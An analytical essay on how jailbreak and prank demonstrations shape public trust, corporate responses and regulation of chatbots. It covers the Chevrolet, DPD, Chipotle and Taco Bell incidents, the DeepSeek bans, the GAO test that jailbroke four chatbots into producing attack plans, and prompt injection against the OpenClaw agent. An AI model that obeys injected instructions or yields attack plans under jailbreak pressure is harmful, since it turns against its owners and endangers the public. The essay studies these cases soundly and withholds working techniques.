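Many participants treated their questions as a personal audit, according to *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, an account of the project by the University of Maryland, which took part in it. They tried obvious tests, such as checking for political favouritism or asking for instructions for something illegal, and took the chatbot to be reliable if it passed. Its professional tone, speed and citations also impressed them. A chatbot can have all these qualities and refuse to provide a bomb recipe, yet still have a subtle bias.

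An amateur who searches a chatbot for hidden bias and finds none should be only mildly reassured. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a chatbot has a particular hidden bias. If a short session would expose a real bias 20% of the time, and the person would wrongly flag a harmless answer as biased 5% of the time, finding nothing should lower the probability to about 56%, while flagging something should raise it to about 86%. Someone who flags a fault and becomes more confident that the chatbot is unbiased has misread the evidence.

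People who find a fault in a chatbot could still reasonably decide that it answers questions better than they had thought. A single rating of trustworthiness can combine usefulness, honesty and safety. The increase that Tolsdorf and colleagues observed may come largely from time spent with a helpful chatbot, and ordinary conversation might have had the same effect.

Their result does not contradict the spillover experiments, because probing a chatbot differs from watching someone else break it. The person probing sees the whole session, including refusals and dozens of competent answers, while a viewer sees one exchange chosen because it went wrong. The prober also knows how much pressure it took to get a bad answer, which a screenshot can hide. And amateurs rarely find the worst failures, while the people who publish jailbreaks are often very good at finding them.

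Feelings may also affect trust. Someone who probes a chatbot is also using it and may enjoy its help, which would make its risks seem smaller under the affect heuristic. Someone who sees only a screenshot of a weapons-related jailbreak feels the fear without getting any of the benefit. If the screenshot shows the chatbot falling for a childish trick, the viewer may also judge the chatbot as they would a gullible person.

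The Tolsdorf study suggests that a developer could reassure people after a frightening jailbreak by inviting them to try the product, since most would not reproduce the jailbreak. They would perhaps be too reassured, because anyone with the right prompt could still exploit the flaw.

### Reading about AI in the news

Most consumers learn about AI from the news, not by probing chatbots or following jailbreakers. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) tested how consumers react to reports of AI's successes. In March and April 2024, 1,491 members of a nationally representative American panel each read three short texts, about language, medicine and dating. One group read about AI, including GPT-4, chatbot companions and a system for detecting cervical cancer. The other group read about scientific findings that did not involve AI, such as how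 babies learn language from rhythm.

People trusted the AI advances less in all three areas. The gap was 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating. It was wider among women than men, and for language and dating it was also wider among people over 60. How much participants already knew about AI or science made no difference.

This does not show that reading about AI lowers trust, because the study had no group that read nothing and did not measure trust beforehand. The texts also differed in more than the presence of AI, since trusting a chatbot companion may mean being willing to confide in it rather than believing a finding, as with the text about babies.

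Respondents were most accepting of AI in medicine, where mistakes can kill. Excitement accounted for about half of the small gap there, while for language, fear mattered more than excitement. A jailbreak might therefore do more harm to a product that people already find unsettling, such as a companion chatbot, than to one with an obvious benefit. This is a guess, because Nikolova and Angrisani did not test the effect of bad news.

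### Whether people who distrust chatbots avoid them

Distrust does not necessarily make people stop using chatbots. In F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, about 84% of active users had at least two concerns about chatbots but used them at least weekly. Some 81% of users felt uncertain at some point, and 42% said this was because they could not tell whether an answer was accurate. F-Secure sells security software and benefits from consumers' worries, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but its commercial interest does not obviously explain why worried people keep using chatbots.

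A more basic problem with surveys of current users is that they leave out people who have quit. If a scandal drove away the most worried tenth of a chatbot's customers, average trust among the rest would be higher, so a poll of users could show growing confidence during a collapse in trust. Only a study that follows the same people over time, or usage records from before and after an event, could rule this out.

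In F-Secure's survey, 51% of non-users said they would not use a chatbot even if it came with a strong security guarantee. Some may not believe such guarantees, but others probably have no need for a chatbot or object to AI for different reasons. For this group, a jailbreak demonstration would confirm a decision they had already made. The other half may matter more, because security fears might be keeping some of them away.

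People who had experienced a chatbot's failures directly varied in how much trust they lost. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports how users responded to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. After experiencing them, 49% said their trust was unchanged, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some carried on using ChatGPT more carefully. Participants also adjusted their trust to the stakes, which is close to proportionate caution, and one had little trust "especially with important topics". Unlike a hallucination, though, a jailbreak performed by a stranger usually doesn't affect the user directly.

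Heavy users tend to be the most trusting. *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey of 123 Americans, sorted respondents into sceptics, cautious trusters and confident adopters. How often they used chatbots distinguished the groups better than anything else. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot show whether distrust keeps people from using chatbots or using them builds trust, as it seems to have done in the probing study.

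General questions about trust may miss the effect of jailbreaks. The risk questions in the same survey covered offensive, discriminatory, false and unhelpful answers, which users can see for themselves. The researchers deliberately left out malicious use because they considered it outside an individual's own conversations. Someone could therefore score as a confident adopter and still fear what terrorists might do with the same chatbot.

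The available evidence suggests that distrust affects how people use chatbots more than whether they use them. The main exception is the parenting-chatbot experiment, in which strange mistakes reduced both interest and use. Its participants were deciding whether to try an unfamiliar product and could read articles instead, whereas people who rely on a chatbot every day have more to lose by giving it up.

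Jailbreak demonstrations appear to change how people use chatbots less than their stated worries would suggest. F-Secure found that 36% of users rarely or never check an answer that sounds confident, although 90% felt that checking was up to them. A consumer can distrust AI and still be complacent enough to copy out a confident answer about medication without checking it. For most people, proportionate caution after a jailbreak would mean checking important answers and not sharing secrets with the chatbot.

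### An experiment on watching a jailbreak

Researchers could test how demonstrations affect consumers by randomly assigning people to watch different short videos. The videos would be staged and would hide the working prompt and any dangerous output, so that nobody learned a usable technique.

| Group | What participants watch | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A video about an unrelated technology | Trust and use without any demonstration |
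| 2 | A chatbot helps with a letter and refuses a dangerous request | Whether a visible refusal reassures people |
| 3 | A retailer's chatbot swears at a customer | The effect of a harmless prank |
| 4 | A leading chatbot agrees to help with a weapon | The effect of a frightening jailbreak without context |
| 5 | The same video, then an independent test that found the help useless | Whether good evidence calms people |
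| 6 | The same video, then an independent test that found the help valuable | Whether good evidence alarms people |

Groups 5 and 6 are the most important for judging whether people's concern is proportionate to the evidence. If it is, group 6 should be much more concerned than group 5. If both groups react in the same way as group 4, they are responding to the video and ignoring the test.

Afterwards, participants would rate how much they trust the chatbot in the video, a rival chatbot and an unrelated AI system, such as one that reads medical scans. Comparing these ratings would show how far distrust spreads. The researchers would ask separately about specific rules, because someone may want a developer to fix a product without wanting a government to ban it. With participants' consent, they would also record how often each participant used chatbots over the next month and for what.

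Studying use takes many more participants than studying opinion. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in trust would take about 390 people per group, with the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect. If a demonstration reduced the share of people who use a chatbot weekly from 60% to 55%, detecting the change would take roughly 1,530 people per group, or more than 9,000 for all six groups. This may be one reason researchers so often collect only ratings.

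A second part of the experiment could explain why probing and watching seem to have different effects. One participant would try to find a chatbot's faults, a second would watch a recording of the entire session, and a third would see only the worst exchange. If the first two trusted the chatbot about equally and the third trusted it much less, the difference would come from showing only the worst exchange. If the first trusted it more than the second did, something about doing the probing oneself would also matter.

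## Effects on organisations that adopt AI

When someone publishes a screenshot of a jailbroken chatbot, the company that deployed it usually knows more about the incident than the public does. It has a record of every conversation, so it can count the attempts that failed, and its staff or suppliers can try the jailbreak themselves. The company also has more to lose than a consumer, who can stop using a chatbot they no longer trust. It has paid to connect the chatbot to its orders, stock and customer records, and would need people to do the work if it switched the chatbot off.

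Organisations are also liable for what their chatbots tell customers. The University of Sydney (2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger named Moffatt about a policy that did not exist. When the airline refused to honour the advice, Moffatt sued. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ruled that a company is responsible for its chatbot's outputs.

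An organisation faces more legal risk from a chatbot's plausible mistakes than from viral pranks. Moffatt had asked an ordinary question and believed the answer. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into an absurd deal would have a much weaker claim, because nobody could reasonably take the deal for a real offer.

### What companies did after their chatbots went wrong

Press reports tend to mix pranks with ordinary faults. The table separates them, because companies responded to them differently.

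| Company | What went wrong | Cause | First response | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet of Watsonville, December 2023 | The bot wrote computer code and "agreed" to sell a car for $1 | Prank | The supplier switched it off for that dealer | Other dealers kept theirs |
| DPD, January 2024 | The bot swore and mocked the company | Prank | DPD disabled the AI part of its chat service | DPD said it was updating it |
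| McDonald's, June 2024 | The system added items nobody had ordered | Ordinary faults | McDonald's ended its trial with IBM | It was testing a new system by October 2026 |
| Taco Bell, August 2025 | A customer ordered 18,000 cups of water, and the system repeated questions | Both | Managers reconsidered where and when to use it | It spread to more restaurants |
| Woolworths, February 2026 | The bot talked about its mother | Ordinary fault | Woolworths removed part of the script | It kept the bot |
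| Amazon, March 2026 | The shopping assistant did unrelated tasks | Prank | No visible change by late March | It kept the assistant |
| Chipotle, March 2026 | The ordering bot wrote computer code | Prank | Chipotle restricted it to relevant topics | It kept the bot |

The Chevrolet bot came from Fullpath, a software company that supplied several hundred car dealers. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), a software engineer browsing for a car noticed the words "powered by ChatGPT", asked the bot for some code and posted the result. Others joined in, and one got the bot to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The dealership did not honour the deal.

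*There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership's AI Chatbot This Weekend*, in The Autopian, reports Fullpath's claim that its bot had "thwarted every attempt" and never shared dealership data. The first part can't be true if it includes the widely seen pranks. But Business Insider confirmed from some of the logs that the bot had often refused silly requests. If, hypothetically, ten of the 3,000 attempts worked, the failure rate was one in 300 against people who were trying hard, some of them for hours.

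Fullpath also released an update to identify and ban pranksters. About a day after the first posts, The Autopian found that the bots were refusing questions unrelated to cars. Its reporter later asked another Chevrolet dealer's bot for an electric Blazer at $1, and it declined. Fullpath insisted that normal shoppers do not play such pranks. One of The Autopian's readers, who claimed to have managed call centres for ten years, replied that pranks were absolutely normal. Organisations that deploy chatbots should probably plan for them.

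Ashley Beauchamp, who could not get help with a missing parcel, asked the parcel company DPD's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad DPD was, and it did both. The Independent's *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company* quotes DPD's explanation that the AI element had run successfully for years until an error in a system update the day before. DPD went further than Fullpath by immediately disabling that element, though it continued to offer human customer service. It did not say how long the AI would be off.

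Because DPD already had people answering customers, it could easily switch off the AI while it looked for the fault. But Beauchamp's first complaint was that the chatbot was useless at answering queries, and stopping it from swearing would not fix that.

### Drive-throughs and the difference between pranks and errors

McDonald's began testing IBM's automated ordering in 2021 and eventually used it at more than 100 American restaurants. Customers posted videos of orders that had gone wrong even though they had not tried to trick the system, such as one that ended up with nine sweet teas.

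When McDonald's ended the trial in 2024, its chief restaurant officer for the United States wrote that there had been "successes to date" and that the company would decide on a future voice-ordering system by the end of the year (Fortune, 2024). Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot After Its Drive-Thru Bot Became a Viral Nightmare* (2026) reports that by October 2026 McDonald's was testing Archy, an assistant built through a partnership with Google, and expected a wider American launch in 2027. The longest withdrawal in the table therefore lasted about two years and ended with a different supplier. McDonald's reports that Archy gets more than 90% of orders right, but it has not published a comparable figure for the IBM system.

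Taco Bell had voice AI at more than 500 drive-throughs when videos of the system spread in August 2025. The BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* reports that one clip had more than 21.5 million views on Instagram. In it, a man orders a large Mountain Dew and the system keeps asking what he would like to drink with it. The order for 18,000 cups of water was a prank. The BBC says it seemed to crash the system, but Restaurant Technology News' *How Taco Bell's AI Drive-Thru Became a Viral Sensation for the Wrong Reasons* (2025) says the system processed it.

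Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, admitted that the technology sometimes disappointed him. He said the company would think carefully about where to use it and would coach restaurants on when to monitor it or step in. Restaurant Technology News adds that Taco Bell advised franchisees to pair it with human staff at busy times. At the time, the company seemed to be starting to pull back from the technology.

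Taco Bell kept expanding its drive-thru voice AI after the videos, adding roughly as many restaurants as it had between two earlier counts. One of those counts, by Restaurant Business, was just over 100 restaurants in 13 states. Fox Business' *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* puts the system at over 890 restaurants in 38 states. Taco Bell says that orders take no longer with the AI and that restaurants using it keep their employees for longer. But the chain chose which restaurants got the system, so the better retention may have another cause.

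Staff still often have to step in at some restaurant chains that use voice AI. In a 2025 study by the research firm Intouch Insight, mystery shoppers made 120 visits to three such chains. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion shows the drive-thru has entered a new phase* reports that employees had to intervene in 30% of the interactions at Taco Bell, 33% at Wendy's and 3% at Bojangles. The article reads like promotion for Hi Auto, which supplies Bojangles, and the samples were small. If the visits were split evenly, each chain had about 40, and Taco Bell's true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. Even so, the gap between Bojangles and the other two chains is too large to be explained by chance.

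These interventions probably matter more to a restaurant manager than the order for 18,000 cups of water. If an employee has to step in on nearly one order in three, the system saves much less labour than its owner expected.

### Free computing from a burrito bot

The pranks of 2026 were often meant to get free use of a company's AI more than to embarrass the company. In March, people discovered that Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering bot, would answer programming questions. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reports that Chipotle soon stopped the bot from discussing irrelevant subjects. Customers mostly joked about the incident.

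Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that one developer then worked out how Pepper communicated with Chipotle's servers, and another connected the bot to a popular programming tool under the name ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle quickly changed its system to block this and again kept the bot. The second developer had also published a guide to doing the same to other companies, including Home Depot and Expedia.

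Specialists disagree about how much it costs a company when people use its chatbot for coding. CX Foundation warned that Chipotle could have lost significant sums on computing. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor interviewed by Gizmodo, thought the activity did not meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs, which would make damages hard to establish. Both could be right, depending on how many people do it. A few requests for snippets of code cost almost nothing, but thousands of programmers doing their daily work through Chipotle's chatbot would produce a noticeable bill.

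Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, had the same weakness, and outsiders could still get it to do unrelated tasks when CX Foundation published its article on 24 March. Amazon may have been preparing a fix, or may have decided the problem wasn't worth fixing. CX Foundation considers such failures a serious crisis of trust only if they involve prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice.

### Why narrowing a chatbot usually beats removing it

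Companies tend to restrict a pranked chatbot instead of removing it, and an illustrative calculation shows why. Suppose a chatbot saves $2 on each of 10,000 conversations a month, or $20,000. Once a year a prank goes viral and costs $30,000 in staff time, repairs and lost sales, which averages $2,500 a month. Restricting the chatbot and checking a sample of its conversations would cost $1,500 a month and prevent four pranks in five, saving $2,000, for a net gain of $500. Removing the chatbot would avoid the full $2,500 loss but give up the $20,000 in savings.

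If the chatbot instead gives a wrong answer in 1% of ordinary conversations, and each wrong answer costs $300 to fix, the resulting 100 mistakes a month cost $30,000, which is more than the chatbot saves. The company should then remove it, or at least stop using it for the tasks where it makes those mistakes, even if nobody has posted a jailbreak video.

McDonald's and Taco Bell roughly fit this reasoning. McDonald's gave up a system that struggled with everyday orders, and Taco Bell kept one it considered good enough with a person nearby. DPD fits less well because it disabled its AI over a prank. However, it had human staff to fall back on and believed a recent update was at fault.

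Narrowing what a chatbot does also takes work. Ian Jacobs, an analyst quoted by CX Foundation, recommends enforcing its limits in the product as well as in its written instructions, so that the system refuses or redirects requests outside its job. The chatbot then needs reliable material for the questions it may still answer. One bank had 15,000 internal articles for its contact centre, too many and too poor to use, so it assigned 50 of its best customer-service staff to review and rewrite the answers for three months.

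Human review may also protect other companies' reputations, since people in the spillover experiments generalised less from an algorithm's failure when a person made the final decision.

The evidence for other changes is weaker. Taco Bell was already trying both an outside supplier and its parent company's own technology before the viral videos, so the videos don't explain why it had two options. McDonald's changed supplier because of accuracy. A stronger reason to keep a second supplier is that a company can suddenly lose access to a model, as Claude Fable 5's customers did in June 2026. Chipotle's terms of use already barred people from altering its services for unintended purposes, but this did not prevent pranks. Companies seldom publish their agreements with AI suppliers, so outsiders can't tell whether pranks have made those agreements stricter.

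### DeepSeek and the question of where the data goes

Organisations sometimes ban an AI product. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app topped Apple's American download chart. On 29 January the security company Wiz revealed that DeepSeek had left a database of chat records and secret keys open to anyone on the internet. Two days later, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts in a jailbreak test.

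A wave of bans came at almost the same moment, so it would be easy to conclude that the jailbreaks caused them. The organisations gave other reasons:

- **The US Navy** told its personnel on 24 January not to use DeepSeek, citing security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use. This was a week before Cisco published its test.
- **Italy's data protection authority** ordered DeepSeek on 30 January to stop processing Italians' data, after receiving what it considered completely insufficient answers about how the company handled that data.
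- **Taiwan's digital ministry** told government agencies on 31 January to avoid DeepSeek because information might leak or cross borders.
- **Australia's Department of Home Affairs** banned DeepSeek from government devices on 4 February, calling it an unacceptable security risk.
- **South Korea's privacy regulator** announced in mid-February that DeepSeek had suspended new downloads of its app until it complied with Korean privacy law.

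The American and Australian wording is broad enough to cover almost any weakness, including weak safeguards. The Italian, Taiwanese and Korean decisions are about data. Downloads resumed in South Korea in late April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, but the model had not become hard to jailbreak. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested a version released in May, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique.

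Microsoft's conduct makes it even easier to tell the two explanations apart. It barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app, and its president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that the reasons were the storage of data in China and the risk of propaganda. Yet Microsoft had been offering R1 to its cloud customers since January, after what it described as safety testing. Customers who used R1 on Microsoft's servers sent no data to DeepSeek, but they were still using a model that people had easily jailbroken. If jailbreaks had been the main concern, Microsoft would have had as much reason to reject the model as the app.

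The security findings may still have mattered. Wiz's discovery gave officials a concrete reason to doubt that DeepSeek would protect their data, and a jailbreak test may have added to a general impression of carelessness. Officials also tend to cite the reason with the firmest legal basis in their public statements. Regulators in Italy and South Korea had clear powers under privacy law, but no equally clear powers over whether a model answers harmful questions.

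### OpenClaw and software that can act

Manipulation played a larger part in the bans on OpenClaw, a free AI agent that became popular in late January 2026. An agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and, with the user's permission, can read email, open files and send messages.

AI agents such as OpenClaw are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. Unlike jailbreaking, where users misuse a chatbot themselves, prompt injection can let a stranger turn the agent against its owner, for example by sending an email that tells it to forward private files. Researchers also found hundreds of harmful add-ons in OpenClaw's public marketplace and a flaw that let attackers take over an installation when its user clicked a malicious link.

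Companies restricted OpenClaw within days. A Meta executive told Wired in February that staff on their team had to keep it off their normal work laptops or risk losing their jobs, because it was unpredictable and could cause a privacy breach. The South Korean internet company Kakao restricted it on work devices to protect company information.

The president of Valere, a small American software company, banned the AI agent OpenClaw as soon as an employee mentioned it in an internal chat. Guy Pistone, the chief executive, feared that the agent could reach clients' sensitive information through a developer's machine. About a week later, Pistone let the company's researchers run it on an old computer to look for flaws and ways to make it safer. They recommended limiting who could give it orders and concluded that users must accept that it can be tricked. Pistone gave the team 60 days to find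 out whether the company could make it safe enough for business use.

Susceptibility to manipulation was therefore one of Valere's reasons, but it mattered because of the agent's access. Tricking a restaurant bot gets someone free code, whereas tricking an agent with access to a client's systems could expose the client's data, and no wording of the agent's instructions would reliably prevent that. Banning such software until someone has tested it is a proportionate precaution, and it causes little disruption in the first week, before any work depends on the software.

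The OpenClaw case also limits the claim that demonstrations change how organisations use AI more than whether they use it. The claim holds for systems that a company has already installed and can restrict. It is weaker for a new product with wide access and no central owner to ask for a fix, because a ban is then the quickest restriction.

### What surveys show about adoption

The cases above are a biased sample, because companies appear in the press only after they have launched something. Press coverage would omit a manager who saw DPD's chatbot swearing and quietly dropped plans for a similar one. Surveys of businesses could in principle detect such decisions.

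Official statistics show that AI adoption has grown quickly despite the publicity. Eurostat found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Statistics Canada found that the share of businesses using AI doubled from 6.1% in the second quarter of 2024 to 12.2% in the second quarter of 2025. Adoption might have grown even faster without the pranks and bans.

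Businesses that don't adopt AI mostly give practical reasons. Lack of expertise is a prominent one in Eurostat's results. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 39% of firms reported difficulty identifying a use for AI, 21% cited cost and 16% cited skills. Among organisations that already use AI, inaccuracy seems to be the most common problem. Nearly a third of respondents to a 2025 survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, reported harm from inaccuracy.

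This evidence does not show that managers are unworried by jailbreaks. Eurostat asks firms that considered AI but decided against it to choose their reasons from a list, which includes cost, expertise, data protection, legal uncertainty and ethical considerations, but not outsiders manipulating the system. A manager who gave up on a chatbot after watching one swear at a customer would have to choose another reason, perhaps legal uncertainty or a lack of expertise.

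## How demonstrations turn into pressure for regulation

A company can restrict its own chatbot in an afternoon, but a legislator who worries about a jailbreak has to persuade colleagues who are busy with other problems. Political scientists have studied why some problems get attention and others don't, mostly by looking at disasters such as oil spills and earthquakes.

### Focusing events and policy windows

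*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, examines focusing events, the sudden, visible events that move a problem up the political agenda. By Birkland's definition, such an event is fairly rare, does harm or reveals that worse harm is possible, and affects a particular place or group. The public and policymakers also learn of it at about the same time, so officials and companies can't agree on a reassuring explanation before the public hears of it.

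The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is a standard example. Lawmakers had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months after the tanker ran aground in Alaska.

Most jailbreak demonstrations are weak focusing events by this definition. They are sudden and public but also common, and the people a future attack might hurt don't know they are at risk, so they can't organise as Alaskan fishermen could.

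John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why even a dramatic event may lead to nothing. He described three largely independent streams: problems that people want solved; policy proposals that specialists have been refining, often for years; and politics, including elections and the public mood. Change becomes likely when the three meet, which he called a policy window. Windows soon close, and someone has to connect a proposal to the problem while one is open.

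A demonstration therefore needs three things if it is to change policy:

- **A ready proposal.** Nobody can draft a good law in the few days that a screenshot stays in the news.
- **A sponsor.** Someone with influence has to argue that the proposal would solve the problem.
- **An official with power to act.** The fewer people who have to agree, the better the chances.

If each decision-maker is 60% likely to agree, a regulator who already has the necessary power would act 60% of the time. A bill that needs approval from a committee, two chambers and a president would become law only about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), assuming they decide independently. Demonstrations should therefore be much more likely to lead officials to use existing powers than to lead legislators to create new ones.

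### A hacked Jeep and a recall within three days

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while journalist Andy Greenberg was driving it on a highway in St. Louis. They turned on the wipers, blasted the radio and cut the transmission from Miller's house, about ten miles away. Wired published Greenberg's article on 21 July. On 24 July, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to update their software.

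All three conditions were in place. Miller and Valasek had been sharing their research with Fiat Chrysler for months, and the company had released a patch five days before the article, though owners had to install it themselves or visit a dealer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration could order a recall if the company refused to issue one. The agency was also about to impose a $105 million penalty on Fiat Chrysler for mishandling earlier recalls, which gave the company another reason to cooperate.

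Two earlier car hacks had less effect than the Jeep hack. In 2013 Miller and Valasek took over a Toyota and a Ford using laptops wired into the cars, and the manufacturers played down the danger because the attack required physical access. In 2010 university researchers took over a Chevrolet remotely, but they told General Motors privately and did not name the model in public. The company took almost five years to fully protect its cars. The cars and companies differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that publicity made the Jeep recall much faster.

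New legislation did not follow. On the day of Greenberg's article, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require federal agencies to set security and privacy standards for cars. They had a dramatic example to support it, but the bill needed to pass both chambers of Congress. It stalled, as did later versions.

In a survey by the car-pricing company Kelley Blue Book shortly after the Jeep hack, 72% of respondents knew about the hack and 41% said they would consider it when choosing their next car. Yet Jeep sold about 25% more vehicles in the United States in 2015 than in 2014. This doesn't prove that buyers ignored the hack, because cheap petrol helped sales and over half the year had passed before it happened, but there is no sign of a boycott in the sales figures.

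### Voting machines at DEF CON

In July 2017, DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, let visitors attack more than two dozen pieces of American voting equipment. One computer scientist broke into a machine called the WINVote over Wi-Fi in about 90 minutes. Six weeks later, Virginia's State Board of Elections withdrew approval from every paperless voting machine still used in the state. The decision affected 22 cities and counties, which had 60 days to prepare for an election for governor.

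Virginia learned almost nothing new from the best-known hack, because it had already banned the WINVote in 2015. The conference mattered because hackers also broke into other voting machines and published a password for equipment that Virginia still used. State officials then had their own technology agency examine the machines, so the board acted on an independent check as well as on the publicity.

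Virginia was also unusually well prepared. Its law already required localities to retire paperless machines by 2020, so the board moved up a deadline that legislators had already set. Russian interference in the 2016 election had made the subject urgent, and the board could act alone. Georgia's officials had access to the same reports from Las Vegas, but they kept the state's paperless machines through the 2018 election.

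The Secure Elections Act, a bipartisan bill, stalled in Congress in 2018. Congress did give the states $380 million for election security that year, which was easier to agree on than new rules.

### How the GAO tested four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a more systematic demonstration with chatbots. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, asked it to examine how people could misuse commercially available AI. The GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, completed its report in October and released it on 18 November.

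*AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a consultant's blog post (Brinsa, 2026), describes the design in detail. The investigators chose the four chatbots using a survey and web traffic data. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing meant to kill many people and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. They opened ordinary subscriber accounts under invented identities, posing as people who knew little about AI. Each test was to end when the chatbot produced potentially feasible information or after 24 working hours, whichever came first.

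The investigators first tried prompts they had prepared from published research, which failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised and jailbroke every chatbot in less than 12 hours. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the techniques as common but does not reveal them. All four chatbots suggested a method of attack, and the plans included specific targets and timing.

The GAO then checked the plans by consulting a bomb squad commander and an electricity industry specialist, visiting suggested locations and looking into whether buying the materials would alert the authorities. It found that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have blocked the view of the target (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). The GAO still judged the plans viable, meaning that a person could probably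 carry them out, but it did not claim that an attack would succeed. It did not verify every step, for reasons of safety and time.

### What the GAO test can and cannot support

The test is good evidence that safeguards on leading chatbots could be broken in spring 2026, which specialists already believed. It is weaker evidence about how often an attempt would succeed, because the investigators tested each chatbot only once, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) explains. If attempts like these succeeded only 47% of the time, all four would still succeed in about one of every 20 such experiments. Readers also can't use the results to rank the four companies, because the investigators did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

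The GAO also concedes that the information "wasn't new". It argues that the chatbots are a concern because they turned scattered facts into a plan within hours, when this would otherwise have taken weeks or months. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports the companies' objection that the GAO had no control group to show what someone could have found with a search engine. The objection is fair, because the GAO is making a claim about how much capability the chatbots add. A second team could have worked on the same scenarios under the same time limit with only a search engine. If that team had also finished within 12 hours, the chatbots would have added very little, but the GAO's claim would be much stronger if the team had still been struggling after 24.

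Google also objected that the GAO had tested earlier models, which is true but doesn't show that the newer ones would have resisted. SpaceXAI noted that the GAO had used a paid American account, which the company treats as lower risk, but a terrorist could buy one too. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can extract harmful content but said it could not verify the GAO's findings.

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and judged that three, or less than 1%, fell short of its current policies. The GAO judged the conversation as a whole and found a viable plan. Both findings can be right, because many replies that each look harmless can add up to a plan, and three bad replies may be all an attacker needs. A regulator who relied on refusal rates would have considered the test a success for the safeguards.

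One company locked the investigators' account after its chatbot had already provided the information. Parts of some conversations also disappeared, and the GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or an error caused this.

### The response in Congress

GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025), a short briefing, had already warned, without a demonstration, that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards. The November report supported that general warning with examples involving four familiar products and plans to attack American cities.

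Hassan was about to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee when the report came out. She announced that one of her first hearings in January would deal with AI risks, and told reporters that an attack planned with AI was "a question of when, not if". The GAO test doesn't show that such an attack is inevitable, because it measured what a chatbot would provide, not how many people want to use it for an attack. But ABC News mentions real cases that make the worry more reasonable. Authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, and Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help.

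Hassan wants to block the release of models without adequate safeguards, make companies report illegal activity to the police and create a process for updating protections. The GAO's evidence supports the reporting requirement and the update process fairly well. One company noticed enough to lock an account, and a prompt report to the police might be useful even when safeguards have failed. All four companies had changed their safeguards by the time the report appeared, so a rule based on the models of spring 2026 would have been out of date.

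The first idea depends on what "adequate" means. If it means that nobody can break the safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute's results suggest the government would have to block every leading model. A workable rule would need to specify how much effort a jailbreak should take and how much harm it could enable.

Senators were drafting similar rules before the GAO published anything. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within a week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that included a power to block unsafe models. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Blumenthal, who had co-sponsored the car-security bill after the Jeep hack, was by then pressing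 congressional leaders to hold a vote on an AI bill with Senator Josh Hawley.

| Proposal in 2026 | Problem it addresses | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | AI systems that escape control | Companies must report safety incidents and be able to shut their systems down |
| Senate draft, September | Unsafe models in general | A legal duty of care for AI companies, a power to block models, and precedence over state AI laws |
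| Hawley and Murphy's bill, October | Hacking by AI agents | Criminal and civil liability for developers and operators |
| Hassan's ideas, November | Chatbots that help plan attacks | Blocking poorly protected models, reporting crimes and updating safeguards |

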